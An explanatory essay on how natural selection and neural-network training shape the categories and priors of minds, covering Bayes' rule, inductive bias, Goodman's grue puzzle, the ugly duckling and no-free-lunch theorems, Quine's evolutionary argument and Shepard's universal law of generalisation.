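# How selection pressures shape the categories and priors of different minds

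## What it means for two minds to differ in categories and priors

Minds go beyond their evidence. When an animal hears a noise, for example, the noise alone doesn't determine which other noises to group it with or what probably made it. The animal groups the noise using categories, which are sets of things that a mind treats alike when it expects, infers or acts. It then judges what made the noise using priors, the probabilities that a mind gives to hypotheses before it weighs the present evidence. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists have long asked where categories and priors come from, including how far they depend on the process that built the mind. That process is natural selection for an animal and training for an artificial neural network.

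Because minds can differ in both categories and priors, two creatures can receive the same evidence and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Suppose two small animals hear the same rustle in the grass, and such a rustle is ten times as likely when a predator is near as when none is. Before the sound, the first animal gives a 1% probability to a predator being near, perhaps because its ancestors lived where hunters were rare. The second gives it 20%. After the rustle, the first animal's probability should be about 9% and the second's about 71%. The first should conclude that it is probably safe and the second that it is probably in danger, even though they agree on how strongly a rustle indicates a predator.

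### Bayes' rule

The figures come from a theorem that Thomas Bayes, a British cleric, set out in an essay of 1764, which appeared after his death. It is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. The odds form of the rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives it, then amounts to this:

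odds of H given E = prior odds of H × (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false)

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The word misleads many newcomers because it sounds like the probability of the hypothesis itself. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is 10 for the rustle. For the first animal, the prior odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. For the second, the prior odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, which is a probability of 10/14, or about 71%. These new probabilities are the *posteriors*.

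More evidence brings the two animals' estimates closer together, but slowly. After a second, independent rustle, the first animal puts the probability of a predator at 50% and the second puts it at 96%. After a third, which may come too late if a predator is nearby, the estimates are 91% and over 99%. Each rustle multiplies both animals' odds by ten, so the second animal's odds stay about 25 times as high as the first's.

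A hypothesis with a low enough prior remains improbable even after evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten in its favor. MIT's *Bayesian Updating* (2014) includes a problem about Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder that often affects the eyes. People with the syndrome are ten times as likely as other people to have at least one of certain eye features, but only 1 person in 15,000 has the syndrome. Someone with such a feature therefore has only about a 0.07% chance of having Marfan syndrome.

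A prior is usually a whole distribution of probabilities, not a single percentage. *Combining information from parental and personal experiences* models how animals combine their parents' experience with their own. In the model, a feature of the environment such as predator density can take any of 100 values between 0 and 1, and the parents begin with a probability for each value. This prior can be wide (almost any density is possible) or narrow (the density is surely near 0.2).

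To say that an animal has a prior of 20% is to describe how it responds to evidence. The animal need not have a number in its head, and a vole presumably does not do this arithmetic. Critics of Bayesian models in psychology have objected that people don't do it either, according to the entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Defenders answer that the models describe a good solution to the problem and leave open how a brain gets near it. The models also fit human behaviour imperfectly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1972 that people who judge probabilities tend to attend to the evidence in front of them and neglect the base rate, which is roughly the prior. For other animals, Valone (2024), in *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals*, found that the predictions of Bayesian models often match behaviour.

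### Categories and similarity

The calculation depended on both animals having a category of rustles "of this kind". No two rustles are physically identical, just as no two ticks of a clock are the same tick, an observation that Epstein (1982), in *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology*, takes from William James. Epstein also quotes the 1976 definition of a category by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues as "a number of objects which are considered equivalent". To consider things equivalent is to ignore their differences, and creatures may vary in which differences they ignore.

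Categories matter before any prior comes into play. A third animal might also start at 20% but lump the rustle of a stalking predator together with the rustle of birds in dry leaves. This broader class of sound might be only twice as likely with a predator near as without one. After hearing the same sound, this animal would have a posterior of 33%, compared with 71% for the animal with the finer category.

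A mind's categories depend on its similarity space, in which things the mind takes to be alike are close together. This space can have different shapes, such as a branching tree or a two-dimensional map. *Probabilistic models of cognition* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2010) describes two experiments that compared these shapes. In the first, people learned that three mammals, such as horses, cows and dolphins, had some property, and then judged whether all mammals were likely to have it. A model that placed the animals on a branching tree predicted the answers better than one that placed them in a two-dimensional space. The second experiment had the same form but concerned American cities and the artefacts found near them, and the two-dimensional model did better. The same people therefore seem to use differently shaped spaces for different subjects, so a comparison between two minds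 has to allow for differences in shape as well as distance.

### Inductive bias

A prior is one form of inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word *bias* for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples the learner has seen. A learner shown that 2 goes with 4, for example, can conclude that the rule is to double the number or to add two. Both rules fit, but they give different answers for 3. Mitchell argued that consistency alone is never enough to choose a generalisation, because many always fit every example. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) restates his argument and extends it to any system that makes inductions, whether or not it learns from training data. Bias in this sense is not a fault, since a learner without it could not generalise at all. But having a bias does not guarantee correct predictions, because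 at least one of the generalisations that fit the data always gets every new case wrong.

In a Bayesian model, the prior expresses the inductive bias but does not specify what that bias consists of in a living or artificial learner. It might be knowledge from earlier experience, a preference for simple hypotheses, or an inborn limit on which hypotheses the learner can entertain.

Artificial neural networks are a real example of the two animals in the grass. Such a network consists of many simple units joined by connections, whose strengths, or *weights*, determine its output for each input. In *What they do when in doubt* (2020), three standard network designs learned from training data that fitted more than one rule. They generalised in strikingly different ways, some from as little as one example, although nobody had deliberately built in these preferences.

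### How selection and training install a bias

Natural selection requires inherited variants that differ in how many offspring they leave. Suppose that 1% of a population inherits a jumpy disposition, and that jumpy animals leave 11 surviving offspring for every 10 that the others leave. The odds that a randomly chosen animal is jumpy start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. If offspring always take after their parents, jumpy animals are the majority after 49 generations, even though no individual has changed its disposition.

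Natural selection follows the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, with numbers of offspring in place of likelihoods. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, points out that many mathematical descriptions of natural selection are equivalent to Bayesian updating, and concludes that selection is itself a process of Bayesian inference. This equivalence does not settle whether organisms that leave more descendants also tend to have more accurate assumptions, which is disputed.

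In *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019) describe priors in biological models of development as adaptations to the range of environments that a lineage has met over evolutionary time. These priors need not be knowledge in any psychological sense. For example, members of a species with a long history of heavy predation may build defences against predators by default, and stop only if they get strong evidence that their surroundings are safe.

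Selection can also set how much a mind updates on evidence. Frankenhuis and Walasek describe the soapberry bug, a seed-eating insect whose males sometimes guard their mates. In Oklahoma, storms kill bugs at random, so the sex ratio varies. Males there guard more when there are many rivals and look for new mates when there are few. In Florida, the ratio is stable, and males guard the same amount even when experimenters put them among unusual numbers of rivals. In Bayesian terms, the Florida males act on a prior so narrow that the evidence no longer changes their behavior.

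Animals that learn also have a second kind of prior. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* distinguishes the priors that natural selection has favoured, which tend to be typical of a whole species, from "empirical" priors, which an individual acquires from its own experience. The same behaviour can come from either kind.

Training works on a single network and needs no generations. It usually uses gradient descent. The network produces an output, a formula measures the output's error relative to a target, and an algorithm calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller. The algorithm then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. For example, a network with one weight of 0.5 that multiplies its input produces 1 from an input of 2. If the target is 3 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 4. At this point the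 error falls at a rate of 8 per unit increase in the weight, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.4, to 0.9. The output is then 1.8 and the error 1.44. Training repeats this step many times, adjusting all the weights at once.

Natural selection and gradient descent are both selection pressures in a broad sense, because each keeps some variants of a mind and discards or alters others. Natural selection discards an organism's inherited traits all together, while gradient descent alters one set of weights in place.

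Training can give a network a bias it did not have at the start. Young children who learn a new word for an object tend to extend it to other objects of the same shape, and this *shape bias* helps them learn words. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), simple networks acquired a shape bias from as few as three examples of each of four object categories, and then applied it to objects they had not seen.

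A neural network has some bias before it sees its first example. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) traces this bias to the network's design, its starting weights, the training method, when training stops and the loss function. Together these make the network more likely to learn some of the functions it could represent than others, so they act as a prior. If the prior suits the problem, the network needs far less data.

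Engineers can even choose the prior. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did so in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023). They drew many practice tasks from a Bayesian prior and trained a network on all of them, so that it started its real task with the bias already in its weights. This is perhaps the closest training comes to an evolutionary lineage, because one process sets the starting point and another learns from there.

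### Where the differences come from

Two minds under different pressures may come to differ because of their senses, the statistics of their environments, and the consequences of their errors. The rustle example shows where each factor has its effect.

A mind's senses determine what evidence it receives and how finely it can divide that evidence, so they affect the likelihood ratio. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch wrote that the attributes a creature can perceive depend on its species. A dog's world must include attributes of smell that people cannot detect, and a dog that smells a predator hardly needs to hear the rustle to know it is there.

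The statistics of the environment act mainly on the prior. Where hunters are common, a high prior that one is nearby is accurate. These statistics also affect how informative a cue is, because a rustle is weak evidence of a hunter in a place where wind stirs the grass all day. Researchers can measure such regularities and ask how best to use them. Geisler and Diehl (2002), in *Bayesian natural selection and the evolution of perceptual systems*, discuss work that compares real perceptual systems with an "ideal observer", a mathematical model that makes the best statistical use of natural stimuli.

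How bad an error would be for an animal affects its response threshold, the probability of danger above which it acts as if the danger were there. It doesn't change the prior or the likelihood ratio. Two animals that both estimate a 9% chance of danger may act differently because a mistake would be worse for one than for the other.

An observer who sees only behaviour can easily confuse an animal's beliefs with its threshold for acting. An animal that bolts at a rustle may have a posterior probability of 71% that a predator is there and a threshold of 50%, or a posterior of 9% and a threshold of 5%. The same problem underlies a standing criticism of Bayesian psychology, that a researcher who can pick any prior can fit almost any behaviour. One remedy is to measure the world independently. In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as a film's takings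 or a cake's baking time, and compared the priors that the answers implied with the real distributions.

Understanding another mind is even harder when it is very unlike the observer's. In the essay *Humans in Funny Suits*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people predict one another by using their own brains as the model, since the only minds their ancestors had to understand in detail worked much like theirs. This method works for familiar emotions, such as a neighbour's anger, but not for an emotion that no human has felt. It also makes people's own categories look like features of the world. Yudkowsky infers this from what human ancestors probably faced and offers no experiment, but it would explain why fictional aliens so often think like the people who invented them.

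Three questions follow. The first is whether different pressures give minds different similarity spaces and priors, or whether the world is structured enough to push them all towards the same ones. The second is how the very long time that human ancestors spent among animals that ate them shaped what people notice, group together and believe. The third is how much logic any mind would need, however it was formed. The rustle calculation already used some, since it assumed that a predator is either near or not near, and that the two probabilities add up to one.

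## Why similarity depends on who is judging

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued over several decades that the world alone does not determine which things are alike. If it did, whenever two minds disagreed about likeness, at least one would be mistaken, as when two people measure the same table and get different lengths. Goodman's Harvard colleague W. V. Quine accepted much of his argument but thought natural selection had fitted the human sense of similarity to the world well enough to be useful.

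### Grue

Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green too. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman invented a rival to the word "green" that depends on a date. With 2100 as the date, a thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green, and these emeralds seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, one dug up in 2101 will be blue, and will have been blue all along rather than changing colour in 2100.

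Bayes' rule does not help here, because the green emeralds found so far have a probability of one under both hypotheses. Anyone who thinks green is far more probable than grue already favored green in their prior.

Goodman answered the obvious objection that grue is a trick word with a date hidden in it by showing that green would also need a date if we started with different words. He defined a partner word, *bleen*, which applies to blue things that someone examines before 2100 and to green things that nobody examines before then. A creature that started with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if someone examines it before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

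The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that anyone who learns by induction has to distinguish projectible predicates from the rest. A predicate is projectible if finding it true of some cases is a reason to expect it of others. Slater and Borghini's *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* describes Quine's proposal that projectible predicates are the ones that name natural kinds, meaning groupings that exist in nature and are not just convenient for whoever is classifying. It also quotes Ian Hacking's objection that "projectible" merely names a feature that nobody has yet analysed. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because people have long used "green" in predictions and have never used "grue", which is a fact about people and their language rather than about emeralds.

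### Goodman's case against similarity

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972; French translation, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020), Goodman attacked the natural idea that green things resemble one another and grue things do not. He granted that the future will be like the past, but objected that it will be like the past in some way whatever happens. If you plot a few measurements on a graph, some curve will pass through them and the next point, wherever that point falls.

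Saying how two things are alike, as in "alike in colour", makes the claim definite but makes the word "alike" redundant. Two things that are alike in being red are simply both red. Resemblance between pairs is also not enough to build a category. Goodman imagines three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three.

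Comparisons also depend on who makes them and why. A passer-by at an airport may notice the colour and shape of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about where it is going. In another of Goodman's examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid and a third holds water dyed bright red with vegetable dye. The two colourless liquids look most alike, but a thirsty person needs to group the two glasses of water together. The problem arises even with simple qualities such as pitch. Middle C is nearer in pitch to the D beside it than to the C an octave above, yet many listeners would call the two Cs more alike.

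### Counting shared properties

The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed in the 1960s that the number of properties two things share doesn't measure how alike they are if every property counts equally. His result is called the *ugly duckling theorem* because an ugly duckling and a swan would then be exactly as similar as two swans.

An example with three animals, a crocodile, a lizard and a leopard, proves this. We can treat a property as the class of things that have it. Each animal is either in a given class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible classes, including the class of all three and the empty class. Two animals agree on a class if both are in it or both are out of it.

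| Pair | Classes that contain both | Classes that contain neither |
|---|---|---|
| Crocodile and lizard | {crocodile, lizard}, {all three} | {leopard}, the empty class |
| Crocodile and leopard | {crocodile, leopard}, {all three} | {lizard}, the empty class |
| Lizard and leopard | {lizard, leopard}, {all three} | {crocodile}, the empty class |

Every pair matches on exactly four of the eight classes. The same reasoning works for any number of things, *n*. Two things can match on a class in two ways, both in or both out, and each of the other *n* − 2 things can be in or out independently. Any pair therefore matches on 2 × 2ⁿ⁻² = 2ⁿ⁻¹ classes, which is half of the total. Goodman makes a similar count in his essay, but he includes only the classes that contain both things, and finds 2ⁿ⁻² of them for every pair.

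Similarity appears only when some classes count for more than others. Suppose an animal is comparing a crocodile, a leopard and a lizard, which form eight possible classes, counting the empty one. It gives a weight of 10 to the class {crocodile, leopard}, because both might eat it, and a weight of 1 to each of the other seven. The classes that include both the crocodile and the leopard, or neither, then have a total weight of 13, while the total for each other pair is 4. A second animal with access to the same facts about all three would find the crocodile and the lizard most alike if it gave the weight of 10 to {crocodile, lizard} instead, perhaps because it attends to scales.

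Refusing to count a class as a property means giving it a weight of zero. One can reasonably do this for most of these classes, such as "is either a lizard or a leopard", but one still has to explain where the weights come from. The grue puzzle makes it hard to say that some properties are simply the basic ones.

Psychologists have put such weights into their models openly. In Amos Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977), the similarity of *a* to *b* is

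θ × f(features they share) − α × f(features only *a* has) − β × f(features only *b* has)

where f gives a set of features its weight, and θ, α and β set how much shared and distinctive features matter. Tversky also showed that the weights move with context. When people had to pick the country most like Austria, their preference between Sweden and Hungary depended on whether the third option was Poland or Norway.

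### No free lunch

Each of the eight classes is also a possible answer to the question of which of the three animals are dangerous. Say an animal has learned that crocodiles are dangerous and lizards are not, and it now meets its first leopard. Two of the eight answers fit what it knows: either only crocodiles are dangerous, or both crocodiles and leopards are. If all eight answers were equally probable at the start, there is a 50% chance that the leopard is dangerous. The animal will then be right half the time whether it reasons from size, reasons from scales or guesses at random.

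In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved one of the results known as the *no free lunch* theorems. It shows that all learning methods make the same expected number of errors on cases they have not seen, when those errors are averaged equally over every possible rule connecting cases to answers. This holds even for a method that always predicts the opposite of what past cases suggest.

The theorem depends on the even average, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose there are twenty emeralds, each either green or blue. They can be coloured in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If all of these are equally probable, then after nineteen green emeralds the twentieth is still as likely to be blue as green, because one colouring of each kind remains. A learner could never infer anything about what it hasn't seen from what it has. The assumption also puts the chance that all twenty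 stones match at about 1 in 500,000. Giving every world equal weight therefore means being almost certain that the world has no pattern worth learning.

Wolpert did not claim that real problems are evenly distributed. When they aren't, a learner's success depends on how well its bias matches the actual probabilities. If leopards are dangerous in 80% of the places where crocodiles are dangerous and lizards aren't, an animal that groups leopards with crocodiles will be right 80% of the time, and one that groups them with lizards will be right 20% of the time. So the theorem allows some learners to do far better than others in the actual world, but only if they have a bias that suits it.

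### Quine's evolutionary argument

Humans and other animals plainly do better than chance, and Quine wanted to know why. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, related the grue puzzle to what he called "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". Laid out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. Induction relies on a standard of similarity, because a creature expects from a thing what it has met in similar things.
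2. A creature cannot get all of that standard from experience, because learning from experience already uses one. Some spacing of qualities must therefore be innate.
3. The innate spacing is inherited.
4. Creatures whose spacing leads them into bad inductions tend to leave fewer offspring.
5. The spacings that survive, ours included, therefore fit the regularities of nature.

In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine writes cautiously that *insofar as* our sense of similarity fits those regularities, it is "presumably" a product of natural selection. He takes the success of everyday induction as given and offers selection as the explanation.

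The first premise is close to a truism. An observer usually learns which things an animal takes to be similar by watching how it generalises, and Goodman suspected that inductive practice sets the standards of similarity rather than the reverse. The premise has more content if an animal's generalisations are regular enough that some predict others. The psychologist Roger Shepard later proposed a law describing such a regularity.

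The second premise is the strongest. Quine illustrates it with an animal that is rewarded for responding to a red circle and afterwards responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If the animal had no prior spacing of colours and shapes, every later stimulus would be equally like the red circle, and it could not learn any particular habit from the reward. The argument leaves open how much is innate, though, and the starting spacing could be quite minimal.

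That matters for the third premise. In a comment beneath the quotation, Evolving Thoughts agrees with Quine only roughly, and suggests that we inherit dispositions to form a measure of similarity, not the measure itself. If so, two members of one species that grow up in different surroundings may form different measures. Quine could probably accept this, since he thought a person's standards of similarity change and multiply with age.

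The fourth premise needs a qualification, because a bad induction that never reduces an animal's number of offspring will persist, and some errors may even increase that number. Selection can also act only on variants that have arisen.

Past selection cannot have favoured green and blue over grue and bleen if the date in the definitions of grue and bleen is set at 2100. Ancestors that grouped things as grue and bleen would have behaved exactly like ancestors that grouped them as green and blue, and would have left just as many descendants. A biologist would reply that such ancestors almost certainly never existed, because a nervous system would need some mechanism to switch its groupings on a date that no animal had reached. That seems right, but it is an induction made with ordinary categories, so it would not persuade someone who doubted those categories.

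According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, Quine held that even the claim that science is the best way to find out about the world must rest on science, and he accepted the circularity. If we accept it too, the argument explains within biology why animals like us predict as well as we do, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts all induction at once.

### What the spacing fits

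The argument's conclusion is too strong if "nature" means the world in general. Selection can fit a creature's spacing of qualities only to regularities that affected its ancestors' survival and reproduction. Quine himself gave the best example: "Colour is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles." Nathan (2009) remarks in *Simple Colours* that most philosophers would agree with at least the second half. Colour helps an animal find ripe fruit, but it is of little use in physics for sorting matter.

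Quine concluded that science outgrows the animal sense of similarity. Slater and Borghini quote his example from chemistry, where two molecules match if they contain atoms of the same elements in the same arrangement. To the eye, a gold nugget is more like a lump of pyrite (fool's gold) than like gold dissolved in seawater, but in chemical composition it is more like the dissolved gold. People can evidently learn standards of similarity that selection never gave them, so their inherited sense of similarity doesn't permanently limit them. But they had to start from it, and it is an open question how far a creature that started from a very different one would get toward the same standards.

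Animals shaped by different selection pressures can draw different lessons from the same experience. Suppose a bird feeds by day in a forest where red berries are poisonous and smell doesn't show which berries are safe. A small mammal feeds by night in another forest, where musty berries are poisonous and colour doesn't show which are safe. Over many generations, selection could lead the bird to give colour heavy weight when judging similarity, and the mammal to give heavy weight to smell. If each then ate a red, musty berry and fell ill, the bird would go on to avoid red berries, including sweet-smelling ones, while the mammal would avoid musty berries, including green ones. Both lessons would be correct in the animals' own forests.

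If someone moved the bird to the mammal's forest, it would pass over safe red berries and poison itself on musty green ones. Its weights would no longer match its surroundings, though its reasoning would be no worse than before.

So whether a sweet red berry is more like a musty red one or a sweet green one depends on what the comparison is for. If the purpose is to avoid poison in a particular forest, the answer depends on which berries are poisonous there, not on the bird's judgment. Quine's argument gives a reason to expect the two lineages to agree about whatever mattered in both forests, such as solid objects that stay in one piece when they move, but not about berries.

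### The world's share

Philosophers who believe in natural kinds think that this view gives the world too small a role in determining similarity. Richard Boyd, whose account *Natural Kinds and Naturalised Kantianism* (Massimi 2012) examines at length, argues that inductions do better than random guesses only if their categories fit the causal structure of the world. In his account, many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Feathers, beaks and hard-shelled eggs form such a cluster, so a learner that groups birds together can predict one feature from another. Every weighting of properties is logically possible, as the ugly duckling theorem shows, but on Boyd's account only a few support successful predictions.

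This seems to me the wrong place to stop, because "a few" may still be a large number. In *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, Magnus (2012) agrees that nobody can use just any categories and expect to predict well. But he objects to Plato's image of carving nature at its joints because nature has too many joints. A butcher cuts up a pig in one way, but scientists may describe it as made of molecules, cells or metabolic systems. All of these divisions are real, and which one scientists need depends on what they are studying.

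Massimi also doubts Boyd's view because more than one mechanism can produce the same cluster of properties, so predicting successfully from a cluster does not prove that a mind has found the true structure beneath it. She takes a middle position, in which the world supplies the stable clusters and minds supply the concepts that make them intelligible. Quine's own position is hard to place. Hubálek (2025), in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine’s Naturalism*, reprints a note in which Quine says that relative similarity is objective but natural kinds are not, and then adds that similarity is "projected on the world from our associations".

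The biologist Ernst Mayr was struck that people in the mountains of New Guinea recognised the same species as a Western scientist did. One possible explanation is that the world largely determines how people group things. But Slater and Borghini cite Alexander Rosenberg's warning that even very wide agreement across cultures may reflect a shared human way of seeing. Mayr and the New Guineans had the same kind of eyes and a long common ancestry, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. Agreement between minds with separate histories would be better evidence for the first explanation, provided that the same selection pressures had not acted on both.

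Goodman's position is less extreme than his attack on similarity suggests. In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) reads him as saying that kinds are relevant only for one purpose or another, but that what makes a kind relevant may well be a fact about nature. In the example of the three glasses, a thirsty person would sort them by whether they are drinkable and a painter matching colours would sort them differently, but which glass holds the acid doesn't depend on either person's purpose.

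## How animals generalise from one case to another

A pigeon that has learned to peck at a yellow-green light for food will also peck at a slightly greener one, though less often. In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disc lit by a single wavelength, such as 550 nanometres, then stopped the rewards and showed the birds other wavelengths. The birds pecked less as the wavelength moved away from the training colour in either direction. A *generalisation gradient* is a curve that shows how a learned response weakens as the stimulus changes. *The legacy of Guttman and Kalish (1956)* (Honig and Urcuioli, 1981) reviews twenty-five years of research that followed.

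Researchers can use generalisation gradients to measure the spacing of qualities that Quine thought every learner must have, but the gradients don't show how much of that spacing is innate.

### Shepard's law

If you plot pigeons' responses against wavelength, the gradients for different training colours have different shapes. The American psychologist Roger Shepard treated this as a sign that wavelength was the wrong scale. In 1965 he stretched some parts of the wavelength axis and squeezed others until five overlapping pigeon gradients were as similar as possible. On the new scale, all five fell off in roughly the same way.

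Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that this shape is common to all generalisation. If d is the distance between two stimuli in an animal's similarity space, the chance that a response to one will carry over to the other is approximately

g(d) = e^(−d/k)

where k sets how quickly the curve falls. An exponential curve loses the same fraction of its height with every equal step. If generalisation is 1/2 at distance 1, it is 1/4 at distance 2 and 1/8 at distance 3. Shepard's evidence was a set of twelve gradients from people and pigeons, for stimuli that included colours and speech sounds.

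Researchers derive the distances from behaviour, usually by multidimensional scaling, which *Avian Visual Cognition* describes. A researcher measures how alike each pair of stimuli is for the subject, for example by how often the subject confuses them. An algorithm then places the stimuli on a map so that less similar ones lie further apart. When Shepard did this with people's judgements of 14 pure colours, the colours fell almost on a circle, with red and violet fairly close together even though they are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum.

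This method can fail to produce exponential curves. Any single falling curve can be made exponential by stretching its axis in the right places, but here the same stretching has to work for all the gradients at once. A stronger test is to fix the scale before looking at the responses. Ken Cheng did this with honeybees in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (2000). The bees had learned to find food at a certain distance and direction from a landmark, and Cheng derived the scales for both from theory. The bees' generalisation followed Shepard's law on both scales.

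The early evidence also came from small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh et al. (2024) tested the law on three sets of natural images, using 605,019 human judgements, and again found support for it.

### Deriving the curve

Shepard thought the law followed from a problem every learner faces. Suppose an animal eats a berry and falls ill. Other berries of the same kind are probably poisonous too, but the animal doesn't know how much they vary. In Shepard's terms, the poisonous berries occupy a *consequential region* of the animal's similarity space. The animal knows the region includes the berry it ate, but not the region's size or exact location.

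Let the berries vary only in shade, with the shades numbered along a line, and let the bad berry have shade 0. Assume that the poisonous shades form an unbroken run that is one, two or three shades long, and that every such run was equally probable beforehand. Six runs include shade 0:

- one run of length 1: {0}
- two runs of length 2: {−1, 0} and {0, 1}
- three runs of length 3: {−2, −1, 0}, {−1, 0, 1} and {0, 1, 2}

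All six runs contain shade 0, three contain shade 1, and one contains shade 2. For the animal, the probability that another berry is poisonous should therefore be 1 at distance 0, 1/2 at distance 1 and 1/6 at distance 2. At distance 3 it is zero, because no run is long enough.

This curve is steep at first and then flattens, but it isn't exponential, since it loses half its height in the first step and two thirds in the second. It becomes exponential if runs can have any length and each extra shade halves a run's prior probability. Any run that includes both shade 0 and shade 2 can be shortened by moving its upper end down two places. The shorter run still includes shade 0 and has four times the prior probability. Every run that includes shade 0 comes from exactly one longer run in this way, so the runs that include both shades have a quarter of the total probability of the runs that include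 shade 0. Generalisation at distance 2 is therefore 1/4, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 at distance 1 and 1/8 at distance 3.

Shepard and Kannappan report in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* that any reasonable prior for the size of the region gives an approximately exponential curve. The curve is exactly exponential for the "maximum entropy" prior, which assumes as little as possible about that size.

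On Shepard's account, an animal may generalise between two things that it can easily tell apart. People can see that a red apple and a green apple differ, and still expect both to be edible. Guttman had favoured the hypothesis that animals generalise because they fail to discriminate. The two hypotheses are hard to distinguish when stimuli are very similar, but only Shepard's explains why an animal would generalise across a difference it notices.

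The derivation works best if the regions that matter are not systematically longer in one direction of the animal's space than in another. Suppose a poisonous kind of berry usually varies a lot in size but very little in smell. An animal whose space gave equal room to both would generalise too little across sizes and too much across smells. Shepard and Kannappan therefore expect selection to have shaped the mapping from physical quantities to the animal's space until these differences in length evened out. This prediction about selection makes Quine's suggestion more precise, but an exponential gradient doesn't confirm it.

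### Learning from several examples

Shepard's derivation covers a single example. In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it to any number. Shepard had assumed that the animal meets a berry at random and that the berry happens to fall in the consequential region. Tenenbaum and Griffiths assumed instead that examples are drawn from the region itself, as when a mother robin picks out an edible worm for her chick. Each example is then more probable if the region is small, because a small region has fewer members to draw from. They call the resulting preference for small regions the *size principle*.

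If something had picked the first berry from among the poisonous ones, generalisation in the berry case would fall from 50% to 39% at distance 1 and from 17% to 11% at distance 2. A second poisonous berry of exactly the same shade would lower these figures to 26% and 6%. Under Shepard's assumption, the second berry would make no difference, because every run of shades that includes shade 0 fits two such berries as well as one.

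Tenenbaum and Griffiths also dropped the requirement that hypotheses be regions of a space. Suppose a doctor knows that a hormone level of 60 is healthy. A level of 51 is then more likely to be healthy than 50, because it is closer to 60. But if 60 is a number that fits an unknown mathematical rule, 50 is more likely than 51 to fit it too, because it shares more mathematical properties with 60. The same person can generalise from the same number in both ways, so generalisation depends on which hypotheses the person considers as well as on the stimulus. If each hypothesis is treated as a feature, the formula becomes a version of Tversky's model of similarity, and the size principle explains some of the weights that Tversky's model left as free parameters.

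The size of a category can't fully explain how people generalise. Suppose the examples are 60, 80, 10 and 30, and the possible numbers run from 1 to 100. There are 10 multiples of ten and 50 even numbers, so the four examples are 5⁴ = 625 times as probable under "multiples of ten" as under "even numbers". But "multiples of ten except 20 and 70" has only eight members, so the examples are about 2.4 times as probable under this rule as under "multiples of ten". People ignore the rule, and the model can do so only by giving it a very low prior. Goodman's grue puzzle therefore remains, as a question about which prior to choose. Tenenbaum and Griffiths thought that evolution alone could not have supplied such priors, and suggested that animals inherit tools for learning them.

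### Rival explanations

An exponential curve can also arise without any reasoning about kinds. Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), starts from the limited capacity of the senses. A perceptual system can pass on only so much information, so it will sometimes confuse one stimulus with another. The best it can do is to make costly confusions rarer than cheap ones. Sims shows that in any system that does this as efficiently as possible, generalisation between two stimuli is

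G = e^(s × L)

where L is the cost of confusing them and s is a negative number that depends on the system's capacity. This is Shepard's law with cost in place of distance.

The equation fitted nine sets of human data almost perfectly, including tastes, consonants, musical timbres and patterns of vibration on the skin. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sims inferred the costs from the same confusions they were meant to explain. The theory's other predictions are harder tests. One is that more noise should let less information through and make the gradient shallower. In a classic experiment where people identified consonants through six levels of noise, the measured slopes closely followed the predicted ones.

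Sims also tested JPEG, a common format that compresses photographs by storing an approximation, which slightly changes some pixels. Sims treated these changes as confusions, and they too followed an exponential curve, although JPEG has no concept of a natural kind and makes no inference about what is poisonous. An exponential gradient is therefore poor evidence that an animal infers consequential regions, even if Shepard was right that such an inference would produce one.

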